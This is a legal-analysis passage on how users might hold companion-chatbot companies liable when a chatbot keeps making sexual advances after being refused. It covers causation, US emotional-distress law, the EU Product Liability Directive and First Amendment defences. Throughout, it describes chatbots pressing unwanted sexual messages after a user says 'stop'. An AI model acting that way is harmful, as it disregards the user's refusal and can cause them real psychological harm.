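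To prove causation, the user has to show that the defect led to the message and that the message led to the harm. To illustrate the first step, suppose that after a user refuses, the chatbot makes another advance 10 percent of the time without the blocking program and 1 percent of the time with it. The program would then prevent nine out of ten such advances, so there is a 90 percent chance that it would have prevented this one, which easily meets the usual civil standard of more likely than not. If the program reduced the rate only to 6 percent, the chance would be 40 percent and the claim would probably fail. The company has the logs and test results needed to estimate these rates, so the user's case depends heavily on what a court orders the company to disclose.

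The second step is harder when the user was already anxious or kept using the app. The company would argue that the user could have closed the app. That is a fair point if the user stayed for weeks after the first advance, but not if the message arrived moments after they said "stop".

Most adults' claims would fail because they couldn't show the kind of harm courts compensate. American courts are reluctant to award damages for emotional distress caused by carelessness unless there is also a physical injury, a risk of one, or some special relationship. A reviewer who felt disgusted and deleted Replika would probably recover nothing. One who developed a diagnosed anxiety disorder would have a better chance, but still a poor one in many states. SB 243's $1,000 in damages wouldn't help these adults, because the law's duty on sexual content covers only minors.

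Namvarpour and colleagues cited two EU measures as examples of clearer rules on responsibility. Only one, the revised Product Liability Directive, has since become law, in 2024. It treats software as a product and lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. Courts can also presume a defect or causation in some cases that are too technical for the claimant to prove. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date.

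The directive covers medically recognised damage to psychological health, so a user who developed a panic disorder after a chatbot's repeated advances could have a claim, but a user who was only humiliated could not. The proposed AI Liability Directive might have helped with claims based on a company's carelessness, by letting courts presume in some cases that the carelessness had led to the AI's output. The European Commission withdrew that proposal in 2025, so these claims now depend on each country's own law.

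### Whether the company can call it free speech

An American company might also argue that the First Amendment protects what its chatbot writes. Character.AI argued this in Garcia's case, relying partly on its users' right to receive speech. Conway let the company assert its users' rights but wasn't prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The case settled before she had to decide.

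There are good reasons to protect some chatbot output. The First Amendment covers novels and video games, and people use chatbots to write fiction and discuss politics. If no chatbot output were protected, a government could ban chatbots from criticising the government. The argument against protection is that nobody at the company chose or meant the particular words. But a reader's interest in a story doesn't depend on who wrote it, so at least the erotic roleplay that adults request probably deserves protection.

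An advance made after a refusal is different, even if it counts as speech. In *Rowan v. Post Office Department* (1970), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let householders order a company to stop sending them advertisements they found sexually provocative. The householder alone decided what was provocative, and the Court held that nobody has a right to press their ideas on an unwilling recipient. A law requiring a companion chatbot to stop when the user says so would work similarly. Someone who opens an app to talk about dinner hasn't chosen sexual messages, though a company could object that people open a companion app by choice, while mail arrives uninvited. Such a law would also leave other users free to receive sexual messages.

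The Supreme Court has long allowed states to keep sexually explicit material from children, and in 2025 it upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check ages. Bans on explicit chatbot output to minors are therefore fairly safe from legal challenge. Oregon's ban on simulated romance and New York's on flattery are easier to challenge, because a compliment from a chatbot's character isn't obscene, even when the user is 15.
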